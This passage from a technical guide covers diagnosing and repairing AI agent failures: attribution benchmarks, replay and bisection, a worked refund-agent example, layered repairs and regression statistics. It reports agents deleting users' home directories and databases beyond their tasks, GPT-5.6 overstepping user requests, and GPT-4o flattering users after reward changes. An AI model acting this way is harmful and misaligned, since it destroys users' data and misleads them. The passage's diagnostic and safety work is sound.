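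In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) labelled individual errors within a run. They collected 148 traces from a team of agents that answers research questions and a single agent that fixes software bugs. Annotators with software debugging experience marked 841 errors and recorded each one's location, type, evidence and impact. The types cover reasoning, planning and coordination, and system execution, which includes missing access keys and failures of outside services. Annotating each trace took 30 to 40 minutes.

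Badly formatted output and ignored instructions made up 42% of the errors. But the researchers had given the bug-fixing agent extra restrictions, such as limits on output length, to provoke mistakes, so this figure doesn't describe agents in general. How often an error occurs is also a poor guide to which errors to fix first. About 44% of errors in the group that includes these two types had little impact, while failures of outside services, though rare, could be very hard to recover from.

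Software can now do some of the sorting. *ProbeAgent* (2026) ran agents in 347 generated test environments and grouped 1,244 explained failures into types. In one type, the agent transfers a customer to a person, treats the task as finished and leaves out the required closing steps. This is specific enough for a developer to act on. Labels from a single model need checking, because *MAESTRO* (2026) found that LLM judges given the same failure could disagree about its cause. Types also only describe what happened. In the rug case, a developer couldn't tell from the label "misread order" whether the agent misread it because of the layout of the tool's reply, the length of the conversation or the model's limitations.

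### How well models locate the decisive step

Zhang and colleagues also built a dataset, Who&When, to test whether a language model can find the decisive step by reading the trace. It contains 184 failures from 127 agent teams working on questions that require research. An algorithm assembled most of the teams, and their runs have at most ten steps. The other runs come from Magentic-One, a team that engineers designed. They average about 52 steps, according to Qi and colleagues, and the longest has 130. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the failures. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgments and settled those by discussion.

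The group tried three ways of using GPT-4o to find the mistake. The model read the whole trace at once, read step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the trace that it judged to contain the mistake. Reading the whole trace at once was best at identifying the responsible agent, with 53.5% correct. Reading step by step was best at identifying the exact step, but with only 14.2% correct. On the longest runs, accuracy was close to zero for all three methods. Across the whole collection, however, all three correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents made decisive errors most often. A team could therefore use such a method to decide which part of its system to examine first, even if it couldn't trust the result for any single run.

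By late 2026, the best results were much higher, but they varied greatly between tests. The table gives the share of failures for which a method identified the exact step. Deng and colleagues measured the results in the first two rows, and Qi and colleagues measured those in the last two.

| Test | Failures | Models reading the whole trace at once | The group's own method, best result |
|---|---|---|---|
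| Who&When | 184 | 15–18% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, text sample | 300, with planted errors | 68–72% | 80.3% |
| Customer service | 400 | 42–53% | 52.8% |
| Coding | 86 | 7–17% | 24.4% |

The method behind the first two rows links each step to the earlier steps whose content it uses. In the rug trace, it would connect step 3 to step 4, step 4 to step 6, and step 6 to the payment. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and what they affected, and uses a model to choose among the suspicious steps. Qi and colleagues instead follow each error through the run and discard errors that the agent repaired or that had no effect.

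Some of the apparent progress on Who&When may come from the prompt. Deng and colleagues got 17.9% from GLM-5.2 when it read the whole trace at once. Qi and colleagues used their own prompt with the slightly older GLM-5.1, and their results for the two kinds of team combine to about 34% on the same runs. Deng and colleagues' score rose to 46.7% when answers one step off also counted as correct. An engineer who opens the trace one step away from the error will probably still see it, so exact accuracy understates how useful these methods are on long runs.

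On the customer service test, the closest of these to the refund agent, the elaborate method did barely better than the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 52.5%. On the coding runs, which average 120 steps, it was still wrong in three out of four cases. Annotators also found the coding runs harder. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for several readers, was 0.67, compared with 0.91 for customer service.

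The 80.3% on Who&When Pro deserves the least weight. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the dataset's makers planted one error in a successful run and kept the run if it then failed, so the cause of each of the 12,326 failures is known. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) calls the task "nearly saturated" on runs with a single agent. But planted errors can leave traces that natural ones don't. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that in 310 of 311 runs of one agent, the recorded reasoning stopped at the planted error. Choosing the last step with any reasoning was therefore right 99.7% of the time.

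Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored nearly 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error. On another dataset, a classifier that used only the words of a single turn found 66% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of planted errors and 55% of natural ones. A team that chose between the two by their scores on planted errors might well have picked the classifier, even though it found fewer natural errors.

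The position of the label can inflate scores as well. In Naagarajan and Streif's customer-service runs, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, because they had marked the point of giving up as the cause whenever no harmful step existed. They propose reporting a method's lift,

$$L = \text{Acc} - A_{\text{pos}},$$

where $\text{Acc}$ is the method's accuracy and $A_{\text{pos}}$ is that of the best rule that ignores the content, such as "always the last step". A method that scores 80% where such a rule scores 75% has added only five points by reading the trace.

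Results on TRAIL depend even more on the measure. In 2025 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified both the location and the type of 18.3% of the errors on research questions and 5.0% of those on software bugs. Deshpande and colleagues summarised these results as 11%. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 14.6% and 1.4% when it read whole traces, even after traces too long for it were left out. When it judged each operation separately, it scored 61.6% and 63.8%.

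Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, whose framework produced the higher figures. They measured the share of *reported* errors that match an annotated one. A tool that reported only one error per trace, and got it right, would score 100% while missing most of the roughly six errors in an average trace. On a measure of error types that also penalises missed errors, the gain was smaller, from 0.43 to 0.55 on research questions and from 0.50 to 0.70 on software bugs. Judging smaller pieces evidently helps, but less than the headline figures suggest.

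Giving a model the right answer to the original task doesn't reliably help it diagnose a failure. In *AgenTracer* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 correctly diagnosed 46% of mathematics failures with the answer and 51% without it.

### Testing a suspected cause

Engineers can read a trace to find a step that may have caused the failure, then test that suspicion by replaying the run with the step corrected. In the rug example, they restore the state just before step 4, insert a correct note about the blue rug and let the agent continue. This requires the same version of the agent, a copy of the orders database as it was at that point, and a stand-in for `issue_refund` that doesn't send any money.

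Replay also requires a control, because the agent might read the order correctly the second time even without the correction. Suppose 12 of 20 replays from step 4 end correctly without the correction and 19 of 20 with it. The correction then raises the success rate by 35 percentage points, from 60% to 95%. Replay gives misleading results if the stand-in behaves differently from the real tool, or if the inserted text does more than correct the step being tested. For example, a note reading "sale item, so no refund" would correct step 6 as well as step 4.

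Qi and colleagues turned each diagnosis into advice and reran the same task from the beginning, which raised success by 10.8% on average. This is evidence that the advice was useful, but advice can help even when the diagnosis identified the wrong step.

Engineers can compare a failed run with a successful one without changing anything. They look for the first point where the two diverge, ideally on the same task. Agents can take different valid routes to the same result, so most differences between two runs are harmless, and comparing larger groups of runs is more informative. If 90% of failed refunds (18 of 20) involve orders with several items, compared with 15% of successful ones (12 of 80), the order format is a likely cause.

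Such a pattern is still only an association. Naagarajan and Streif note that failed runs tend to be longer, so anything that happens mostly in long runs will look like a possible cause. FAMAS, a system that Deng and colleagues list, repeats a task many times and searches for steps that occur more or less often when the task fails. IBM's AgentFixer automates another form of trace comparison.

When engineers suspect the system prompt, they can remove one instruction at a time and rerun the same tests, which is how Anthropic found the harmful line about brevity. A prompt with 40 instructions needs 41 sets of runs, including one with the full prompt. The method works only if the tests reproduce the failure. Even if all 40 instructions were harmless, a 5% significance threshold would flag about two of them by chance, so engineers should retest any flagged instruction with new runs.

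If earlier versions of an agent worked, engineers can search back through them to find the change that caused the failure. They take a version that worked and one that fails, test the version halfway between, and repeat with the half that contains the change. This takes about $\log_2 n$ tests for $n$ versions, or six for 64. The versions must still run, which is impossible once the supplier has retired the model they use. Each version also needs several runs, because a fault may appear in only some of them. If a fault makes 30% of runs fail, a single run of a bad version has a 70% chance of passing and sending the search in the wrong direction. With ten runs, the chance that all of them pass falls to about 3%.

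The history must also contain the change that caused the failure. In the lamp case, the April version of the agent would have made the same mistake on 20 May, because the change was in the orders database. If an old version that used to work now fails too, the engineers should look for the cause outside the agent.

### When several changes overlap

All these tests are easiest to interpret when there is one fault. Suppose the shop shortens its system prompt in the same week that the order team starts listing several items per order, and the agent's success rate falls from 95% to 70%. Two quite different situations could lie behind this:

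| Changes in place | Success if the harm needs both changes | Success if either change is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 95% | 95% |
| Short prompt only | 94% | 70% |
| New order format only | 93% | 70% |
| Both | 70% | 70% |

In the middle column, undoing either change recovers nearly all of the loss, so the prompt team and the order team each have apparent proof that the other is to blame. In the last column, undoing only one change recovers nothing, so an engineer who tried them one at a time would wrongly rule out both as causes. Replay has the same weakness. If a run contains two mistakes and either is enough to make it fail, correcting one doesn't change the outcome unless the agent happens to avoid the other.

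Testing all four combinations settles the matter. With $s_{00}$ for the success rate with neither change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ for one of them and $s_{11}$ for both, the interaction is

$$I = s_{11} - s_{10} - s_{01} + s_{00}.$$

In the middle column it is $70 - 94 - 93 + 95 = -22$ points, so almost all of the harm comes from the combination. But ten changes have 1,024 combinations, so engineers usually have to test only a few plausible pairs or make fewer changes at once.

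A search through versions can find the wrong fault. Suppose one fault appeared in version 10 and was fixed in version 40, while another appeared in version 30 and is still present in version 64. Both cause wrong refunds. Starting from versions 0 and 64, the search tests version 32, which fails, then 16, which fails too, and eventually stops at version 10. The engineers have found a real fault, but it has already been fixed, and the other one is still causing wrong refunds.

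Engineers can find causes more easily if they first group the failures, as they do with alarms. The groups may show that two faults affect different customers, as the overlapping bugs at Anthropic did. The engineers can then search for each fault with a test that should fail only when that fault is present.

### An agent that investigates alarms

Amazon uses an agent to do much of this work for at least one service. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the agent investigates alarms about the servers behind Kiro, Amazon's coding assistant. The agent runs on Kiro's own command-line tool, so this is a vendor's account of its own product.

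Each alarm opens a ticket, and each ticket starts an agent session. The agent sees an index of 107 playbooks, each written for one kind of incident, and opens the one that matches. It then queries logs and accounts with read-only access and posts its findings, linking each claim to the query it is based on. The agent only reads data in 96.9% of its tool calls. When a judgment is ambiguous, it consults models from three providers and gathers more evidence if they disagree.

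In the main example, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because responses were stalling halfway. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. By then it had narrowed the cause to two possibilities, a software bug or the scaling of server capacity, but had not established which was responsible. It left the decision to the engineer on call.

A second case shows the value of splitting failures into groups. An alarm seemed to show that an entire model was short of capacity. The agent matched each error with the record of where the request had gone, and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two serving cells, which are isolated groups of servers. Somarouthu writes that the other cells had no errors, which leaves the remaining 3.5% unexplained. The team then suspected that quotas were uneven between cells, and checking this exposed a bug in software that the service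 depends on. An engineer could have done the same analysis, but probably not at night across dozens of accounts.

These were server failures, with error counts and routing records to search. A misread order, like the one for the rug, leaves no such data, so quick diagnosis of Kiro's alarms is weak evidence about diagnosing an agent's own mistakes.

When an engineer corrects Kiro's investigator, the system stores the correction and adds it to every later session. After an unfamiliar incident, the agent also drafts a new playbook for people to review. This saves work when an incident recurs, but a wrong lesson could mislead every later investigation, so the team has to review the agent's notes as carefully as its code. Somarouthu reports that the software that records these lessons once accepted whatever text was pending.

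## What should be changed once the cause is known?

In the rug case, the refund agent read the wrong row of an order and refunded €90 for a non-refundable item. Even with the cause known, the shop can choose among several repairs, each at a different layer of the system. It could tell the agent to read more carefully, change what the agent's tools accept, let customers pick the item themselves, or stop using the agent for orders with several items. Software can write some of these repairs, as a later section describes, but someone still has to choose the layer.

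### The layers of repair

The times in this table are rough estimates for a small team like the shop's.

| Layer, with an example | Time needed | What it affects | Typical side effect | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output checks: block a refund for a sale item | Hours to days | Every run that reaches the check | Blocks some valid requests | Until the data format changes |
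| System prompt: add "name the item before refunding it" | Minutes to hours | Every conversation, if the model complies | Changes unrelated behaviour | Until a new model reads it differently |
| Tool interface: make `issue_refund` take an item number | Days | Every agent that uses the tool | Breaks other users of the tool | Until the tool changes again |
| Memory handling: delete notes about past orders | Days | Returning customers | The agent forgets useful facts | Until the memory system changes |
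| Permissions and sandboxing: forbid refunds on orders with several items | Minutes to days | Every action of that kind | More work for employees | Until someone widens access |
| Workflow: have the customer choose the item from a list | Weeks | Every request of that kind | An extra step for customers | Until the process changes |
| Model training: train on orders with several items | Weeks to months | Everything the model does | Unexpected new habits | Until the model retires |
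| Requirements: decide which refunds the agent should handle | Days to months | All other layers, and the tests | Old tests become wrong | Until the business changes |
| Release process: try each change on such orders first | Days to weeks | Future changes only | Slower releases | Until the team skips it |

An instruction in the system prompt is only part of the text that affects the model's output, so the model may follow it in most runs but not all. Checks, permissions and tool definitions are code, so they apply whatever the model writes. But code can also reliably enforce the wrong rule, as the shop's 30-day check did for parcels collected in person.

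A fix that affects more runs can also do more damage, as Anthropic's line about brevity did in Claude Code. Training affects even more runs. The shop rents its model, so it can't train it.

Changing the requirements means deciding that the agent should do something other than what it was designed to do. Anthropic's lower effort setting worked as designed, so the fix was to accept that users preferred better answers to faster ones. Researchers have given requirements little attention. They account for the smallest share of engineering contributions in the 355 papers Ge and colleagues reviewed, while testing accounts for the largest.

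### Three repairs for the misread rug

Suppose the shop gets 200 refund requests a week for orders with several items, and the agent misreads eight of them. In five, it identifies the right item but copies the price or sale status from another row. In the other three, it picks the wrong item.

The fastest fix is to add an instruction to the system prompt for the agent to name the item the customer means, then copy its price and sale status, before every refund. This change can go live the same afternoon. If it prevents half of the mistakes, four a week will remain. The agent may also start asking customers which lamp they mean when they ordered only one.

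The second repair changes the `issue_refund` tool. At present the agent tells the tool how much to pay. In the new version the agent sends the item's number, and the code looks up the price and refuses sale items. This prevents all five copying mistakes but not the other three, because if the agent sends the grey rug's number, the code finds the correct price for the wrong rug and the payment goes through.

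The third repair is to change the workflow. The customer selects the item from a list before the conversation starts, and code passes its number directly to `issue_refund`. The model no longer chooses the item, so all eight mistakes disappear, provided customers select the right one. The change takes three weeks of work on the website and adds a click for everyone, including the 192 customers a week whose orders the agent read correctly.

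The trace of order 5120 records only that the model noted a price of €90 and no sale, so it doesn't show which of the two mistakes the agent made. If the engineers assumed a copying mistake and changed only the tool, the same customer might get the same €90 again.

### Goblins: a stopgap for a model already in training

A fault in model training takes longest to repair. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a harmless example: the company's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI wasn't alarmed at first, but the pattern became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

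OpenAI found the first clue by grouping ChatGPT's responses by the personality users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

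This explained why goblins appeared in answers given with the Nerdy personality, but they also appeared without it. During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, though only answers given with the prompt earned the reward. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from answers with the prompt to answers without it. Developers also reuse a model's own answers as examples for later training, which can reinforce a habit even after the reward is removed. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5.

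The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Mentions of raccoons and pigeons were part of the habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so filtering out every animal word would have discarded good examples.

These repairs came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex that forbids talk of such creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request, as quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*.

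The instruction dealt with the symptom in one product but left the cause in the model. This was reasonable because the habit did little harm and retraining would have been expensive. OpenAI's account gives no figures for a model trained after the repairs, so it is much stronger evidence for the diagnosis than for whether the repairs worked.

### Deleted files: repairs at three layers

In July 2026, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the investor Matt Shumer reported that the model had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. The software engineer Bruno Lemos said it had deleted his production database. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained that the deletions mostly happened when users had given Codex full access to the computer and were running it without a sandbox, which confines the agent to certain files, and without auto review, which checks risky actions before they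 run (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The fault involved `$HOME`, a variable that holds the path to the user's home directory, where most personal files are. The model tried to point this variable at a temporary directory, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. Sottiaux's statement doesn't include the commands, but an agent could, for example, change the variable in one session and clean up in another, where the variable still has its old value.

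OpenAI had already tried to reduce destructive actions. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published in February, reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt them when they encountered a user's edits. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. It also instructed Codex to ask the user about such conflicts. But this fix addressed only one trigger, and the July incident had a different one because the model was cleaning up after itself.

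There were also warnings before the release. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users had asked for more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, noted that OpenAI had moved its protection against destructive actions from the prompt into the model, and that the score for avoiding such actions had dropped. It is unclear whether this change caused the drop.

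According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026), Sottiaux promised a new instruction to the model, more safeguards in the harness and an effort to steer users towards safer permission settings. The later repairs are known mainly from second-hand reports:

| Layer | Reported change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Codex should not reuse system variables such as `$HOME` | Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* |
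| Checks and permissions | Codex verifies the target before deleting anything, and users can no longer switch on full access by accident | Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) |
| Model training | More reinforcement learning against destructive actions | Daily News |

The check on the target is the most useful of these for people who choose full access, since it applies even when the model ignores its instructions. The sandbox gives broader protection. By default, Codex on a user's own computer may edit files only in the current project, so a command to delete the whole home directory should fail. But a sandbox also blocks legitimate commands. Users can approve these individually, but if they have to do so too often, they may turn the sandbox off.

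Codex also asks for approval before using any outside tool marked as destructive, according to OpenAI's documentation. This protects users only if the tool's maker has marked it correctly. Limits that the operating system enforces don't depend on such labels. Gadget Hacks describes a redesigned sandbox for Windows, in which Codex runs commands under a separate account that Windows cuts off from the internet.

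Training also seems to have helped. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic tests, though the two models differ in many other ways. But the risk remains. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, the user lasertiger blames another GPT-6 model for more than $10,000 in damage, though nobody seems to have verified the claim.

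The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that Anthropic's model mistook a home directory for a temporary backup. Because models from two companies made such similar mistakes, the design they share deserves attention. Both agents could run commands that could erase their users' personal files.

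### Flattery: a repair to the release process

In the third case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made ChatGPT flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that, together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

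By Sunday 27 April 2025, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night, which reduced much of the harm, and began restoring the previous model on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours. The prompt change was a stopgap until the rollback, the proper remedy, was complete. A rollback requires a good earlier version. OpenAI had one, but no earlier version of the shop's agent would have handled the lamp correctly.

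Restoring the old model did not explain why the new one had passed its tests. The update did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery in its release process and relied on the users' ratings. Those ratings were a poor check on this update because thumbs-up data had also helped train it, and a model that learns to please raters tends to do well when similar raters judge it.

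OpenAI therefore changed its conditions for launching a model. It said that behavioural problems such as deception or unreliability could now block a release even when the ratings were good, and that it would give more weight to its testers' impressions. It added tests for flattery, planned an optional trial phase for volunteers and promised to announce even small updates. Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had focused on changing the product through training, system prompts and safeguards.

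The new conditions might catch faults unrelated to flattery, which no repair to GPT-4o could do. They still leave a lot to judgment, because OpenAI set no threshold for blocking a launch. In 2026 it knew before release that GPT-5.6 overstepped users' requests more often than its predecessor, but released it. OpenAI may have considered the rate low enough or the safeguards sufficient, or it may have had other reasons that it has not spelled out.

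### Patch or redesign?

The argument for a quick patch is that harm continues while engineers work on something better. The shop's item list takes three weeks to build. At eight wrong refunds a week, the shop would issue 24 in that time. Adding the line to the prompt would take an afternoon and prevent 12 of them.

The patch can also make the redesign less urgent. With wrong refunds down to four a week, the shop may prefer to spend its time on something else. After six weeks with only the patch, it will have made 24 wrong refunds, as many as if it had skipped the patch and released the list after three weeks. If it delays the list any longer, it will have made more wrong refunds than it would have without the patch.

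Patches also accumulate, and each new instruction can conflict with those already in the prompt. A prompt with 40 instructions contains $40 \times 39 / 2 = 780$ pairs that could conflict, and the next instruction adds 40 more. Most pairs will be harmless, but nobody checks them all. If the shop's prompt already limits replies to 30 words, an instruction to state the item, price and sale status before each refund may leave no room for the explanation the customer needs. It is uncertain how strong this effect is in ordinary prompts. Anthropic's brevity line is evidence that one reasonable instruction can do measurable harm, but not that long prompts do.

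A local patch is enough when the fault is minor, or when it has a narrow cause that will soon disappear. If the shop's policy text gives the wrong end date for a sale, someone should correct the date. The goblin instruction was also good enough for a nuisance in one model, but it lists goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons individually. A rule that has to list its targets this way usually doesn't fix their common cause.

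A redesign is justified when the same cause keeps producing different failures, or when a single failure does irreversible damage. An instruction not to delete the home directory might work in 99.99% of the runs in which the model would otherwise delete it, but developers can't know that rate in advance, and it may change with a new model. A sandbox protects the directory even when the model ignores the instruction. For irreversible actions, code should therefore enforce the boundary from the start, with instructions and training to reduce how often the agent runs into it.

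The emergency measure can also be a restriction. For example, the shop could immediately send all requests for orders with several items to its employees. At five minutes each, 200 requests would take them about 17 hours a week, which is a lot of work to prevent eight wrong refunds of €90 or less. The same amount of work would be justified if the agent were deleting customers' accounts.

### Recording why a fix exists

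A fix can outlast everyone's memory of its purpose. Anthropic's engineers removed a workaround in 2025 because they believed they had repaired the underlying fault, and so exposed the compiler bug that it had been hiding. The opposite mistake is to keep every old instruction because nobody dares to delete it. The shop can reduce both risks by writing a short record for each fix:

| Entry | Record for the line in the prompt |
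|---|---|
| Incident | Order 5120: €90 refunded for a sale item |
| Cause | The agent used the row of another item |
| Change | New instruction to name the item and copy its price and sale status |
| Reason for this layer | Live the same day; the item list needs three weeks |
| Known gap | About half of the misread orders |
| Tests | An order with two rugs: refuse the blue one, refund the grey one |
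| Owner and review date | The engineer responsible, in three weeks |
| Condition for removal | The item list is live, and the tests pass without the instruction |

Later maintainers can use the reason for the layer to tell whether the fix was a considered design or a quick stopgap. The condition for removal matters most for stopgaps. It requires the team to test the agent without the instruction, since passing the tests with it in place doesn't show that the underlying fault is gone.

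This record belongs in the change history or next to the code, not in the system prompt. If it were in the prompt, the model would read it at every request and might act on it, for instance by mentioning order 5120 to a customer. A short reference number is enough to link the prompt to the record.

OpenAI publishes the instructions for Codex, and Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported their ban on mentioning goblins and other creatures as a curiosity. Readers could see what the rule prohibited but had to wait for OpenAI's article to learn why. That article also gives a command that starts Codex without the rule by deleting every line of the instructions that contains the word "goblins". Maintainers could use the same method to check whether a later model still needs the rule. The command also deletes anything else on those lines, so a temporary fix should have a line to itself.

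## How can developers tell that a fix worked and broke nothing else?

After the shop adds the new line to its system prompt, an engineer reruns the request about the blue rug, and the agent refuses the refund. But the old version misread only eight of 200 such orders, so it might well have refused too. To judge the fix, the shop needs a test that the old version often fails, and enough runs to distinguish an improvement from chance.

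### From an incident to a permanent test

The engineers start by reproducing the failure. As in a replay, they use a copy of the order and a stand-in for `issue_refund`, and they run the old version 20 times. Suppose it misreads the order in nine of those runs. If it never misread the order, the test would be missing something that contributed to the failure, such as a note in the agent's memory, and a pass by the new version wouldn't show that the fix worked.

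Recordings make this step easier. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that records every point at which an agent calls its model, uses a tool or chooses its next step. Developers can replay some of these points from the recording and run new code at the others. For the lamp refund, the recording would supply the model's request to pay €84, and the repaired `issue_refund` would run against a copy of the database. The test passes if the tool rejects the request.

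Chawla and Koul built such tests for six incidents, including a refund whose amount came from the order number. In all six, the faulty code failed the test, while the repaired code and a version with a harmless edit both passed. When tests replayed every point from the recording, all three versions failed because the tool never ran. The models were simulations with fixed replies, and the same people wrote the incidents, repairs and tests, so the results are weak evidence of how many real faults the method would catch. The method also suits repairs to code better than repairs to prompts. To test the shop's new instruction, the engineers have to run the model live.

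Next, the engineers replace the customer's name, address and order number to protect privacy, but keep the two similar rugs, their prices and the sale status. Then they run the old version again to check that it still fails. If it doesn't, they have removed part of the cause.

Developers also shouldn't simplify the case too much. *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents* (Barton) describes tests for Bits Investigation, an agent from the monitoring company Datadog that looks for the causes of outages. Each test contains the true cause, which the agent never sees, and a snapshot of the signals available during the outage. The early snapshots held little besides the relevant signals, which made the agent look better than it was. After the team added unrelated services and errors, the pass rate fell by roughly 11%. The team also lost 35% of its tests because some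 of the original data had expired and nobody could rebuild the snapshots. The shop should therefore save the whole context of an incident when it happens, including the customer's other orders.

A test also needs a definition of acceptable outcomes. For order 5120, the agent may refuse at once, ask which rug the customer means or pass the case to an employee. The test should accept all of these and check only that no payment exists and that the agent promised none.

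The expected outcome has to come from the refund policy, not from what the agent currently does. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models wrote regression tests for 145 proposed code changes containing 60,780 planted faults. The tests accepted between 8.4% and 16.9% of the faults as expected behaviour, and they did this more often than they revealed faults. When someone later repairs such a fault, the test fails even though the code is now correct.

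A single recorded order also exercises only a small part of the agent. Chawla and Koul altered their repaired tools in 192 small ways, for example by changing a comparison, and their tests noticed 51 of the alterations. Another 110 made no difference to the recorded input, so no test built from that recording could have caught them. The shop therefore writes variants of the order:

| Variant | Correct outcome | Use |
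|---|---|---|
| Blue rug on sale, as in the incident | No payment | Regression suite |
| Same order, refund for the grey rug | €90 | Regression suite |
| Same request, rows in the opposite order | No payment | Regression suite |
| Customer writes only "the rug" | A question before any payment | Regression suite |
| Three cushions, the requested one on sale | No payment | Held back |
| Customer returns both rugs | €90 for the grey one only | Held back |

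Software can write some of these test variants. *ProbeAgent* turns the explanation of a failure into new runnable tests, and validates each test's checker and reference solution. From the explanation "the agent copied the price from a neighbouring row", it might write tests with orders for quite different products. Nobody looks at the held-back variants while working on the fix, so developers can later use them to check whether the fix works beyond the cases they had in mind.

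### What repeated runs can show

If the new version passes all $n$ runs of a test, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If the fixed agent passes every run and the runs are independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 95% after one run, 26% after ten and 5% after 59. A later section covers failures too rare to find with such tests.

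Scores on whole suites vary as well. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) combined three open models with two harnesses and ran each combination ten times, at two temperature settings, on 500 real software bugs. Although nothing changed between the ten runs, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove this gap. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, after which the agent pursued a different solution in each.

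An average score also doesn't show how often an agent succeeds every time. If it succeeds in $c$ of $m$ runs of a task, the chance that $k$ runs picked at random from the $m$ are all successes is $\binom{c}{k} / \binom{m}{k}$. The mean of this chance over all tasks is called pass^k. One of the agents solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. The last figure matters to the shop because many customers will make the same request and each gets one attempt.

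Now suppose a fix lowers the agent's true success rate from $p_1 = 80\%$ to $p_2 = 77\%$. The shop wants an 80% chance of detecting this fall and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If each version runs on its own random sample of tasks, the number of runs per version is

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2 \,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,(0.160 + 0.177)}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}900.$$

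The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses 1.645 instead of 1.96 because only a fall counts as a regression. This smaller value lowers the number to about 2,300.

Detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many runs, because the formula squares the difference. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites the same ratio from the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, where detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine rounds of all 500 tasks and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that such figures depend on the tasks and models, so each team has to measure its own variation first.

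### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

The shop can avoid most of these runs by testing both versions on the same tasks. Some tasks are hard for any version, and if each version gets a separate sample, one may get more of the hard tasks by chance. Using the same tasks for both removes this source of error.

Suppose 5% of the tasks get worse under the new version and 2% get better. On 610 tasks, the results might be:

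| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 457 | 31 |
| Old version fails | 12 | 110 |

The statistician Quinn McNemar showed in 1947 that only the tasks on which the versions disagree matter for this comparison. Here there are 43 of them. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 31 to 12 has a probability of about 0.5%, so the shop can conclude that the new version is worse. McNemar's own approximation gives the same verdict. With $b$ tasks lost and $c$ gained,

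$$\frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c} = \frac{(31 - 12)^2}{43} \approx 8.4,$$

which exceeds the 5% threshold of 3.84.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapted this test to language models at Amazon. Their formula for its power also gives the number of tasks. If $f$ is the share of tasks whose result changes and $\delta$ the fall in the success rate, then

$$N = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2 \, f}{\delta^2} = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.07}{0.03^2} \approx 610.$$

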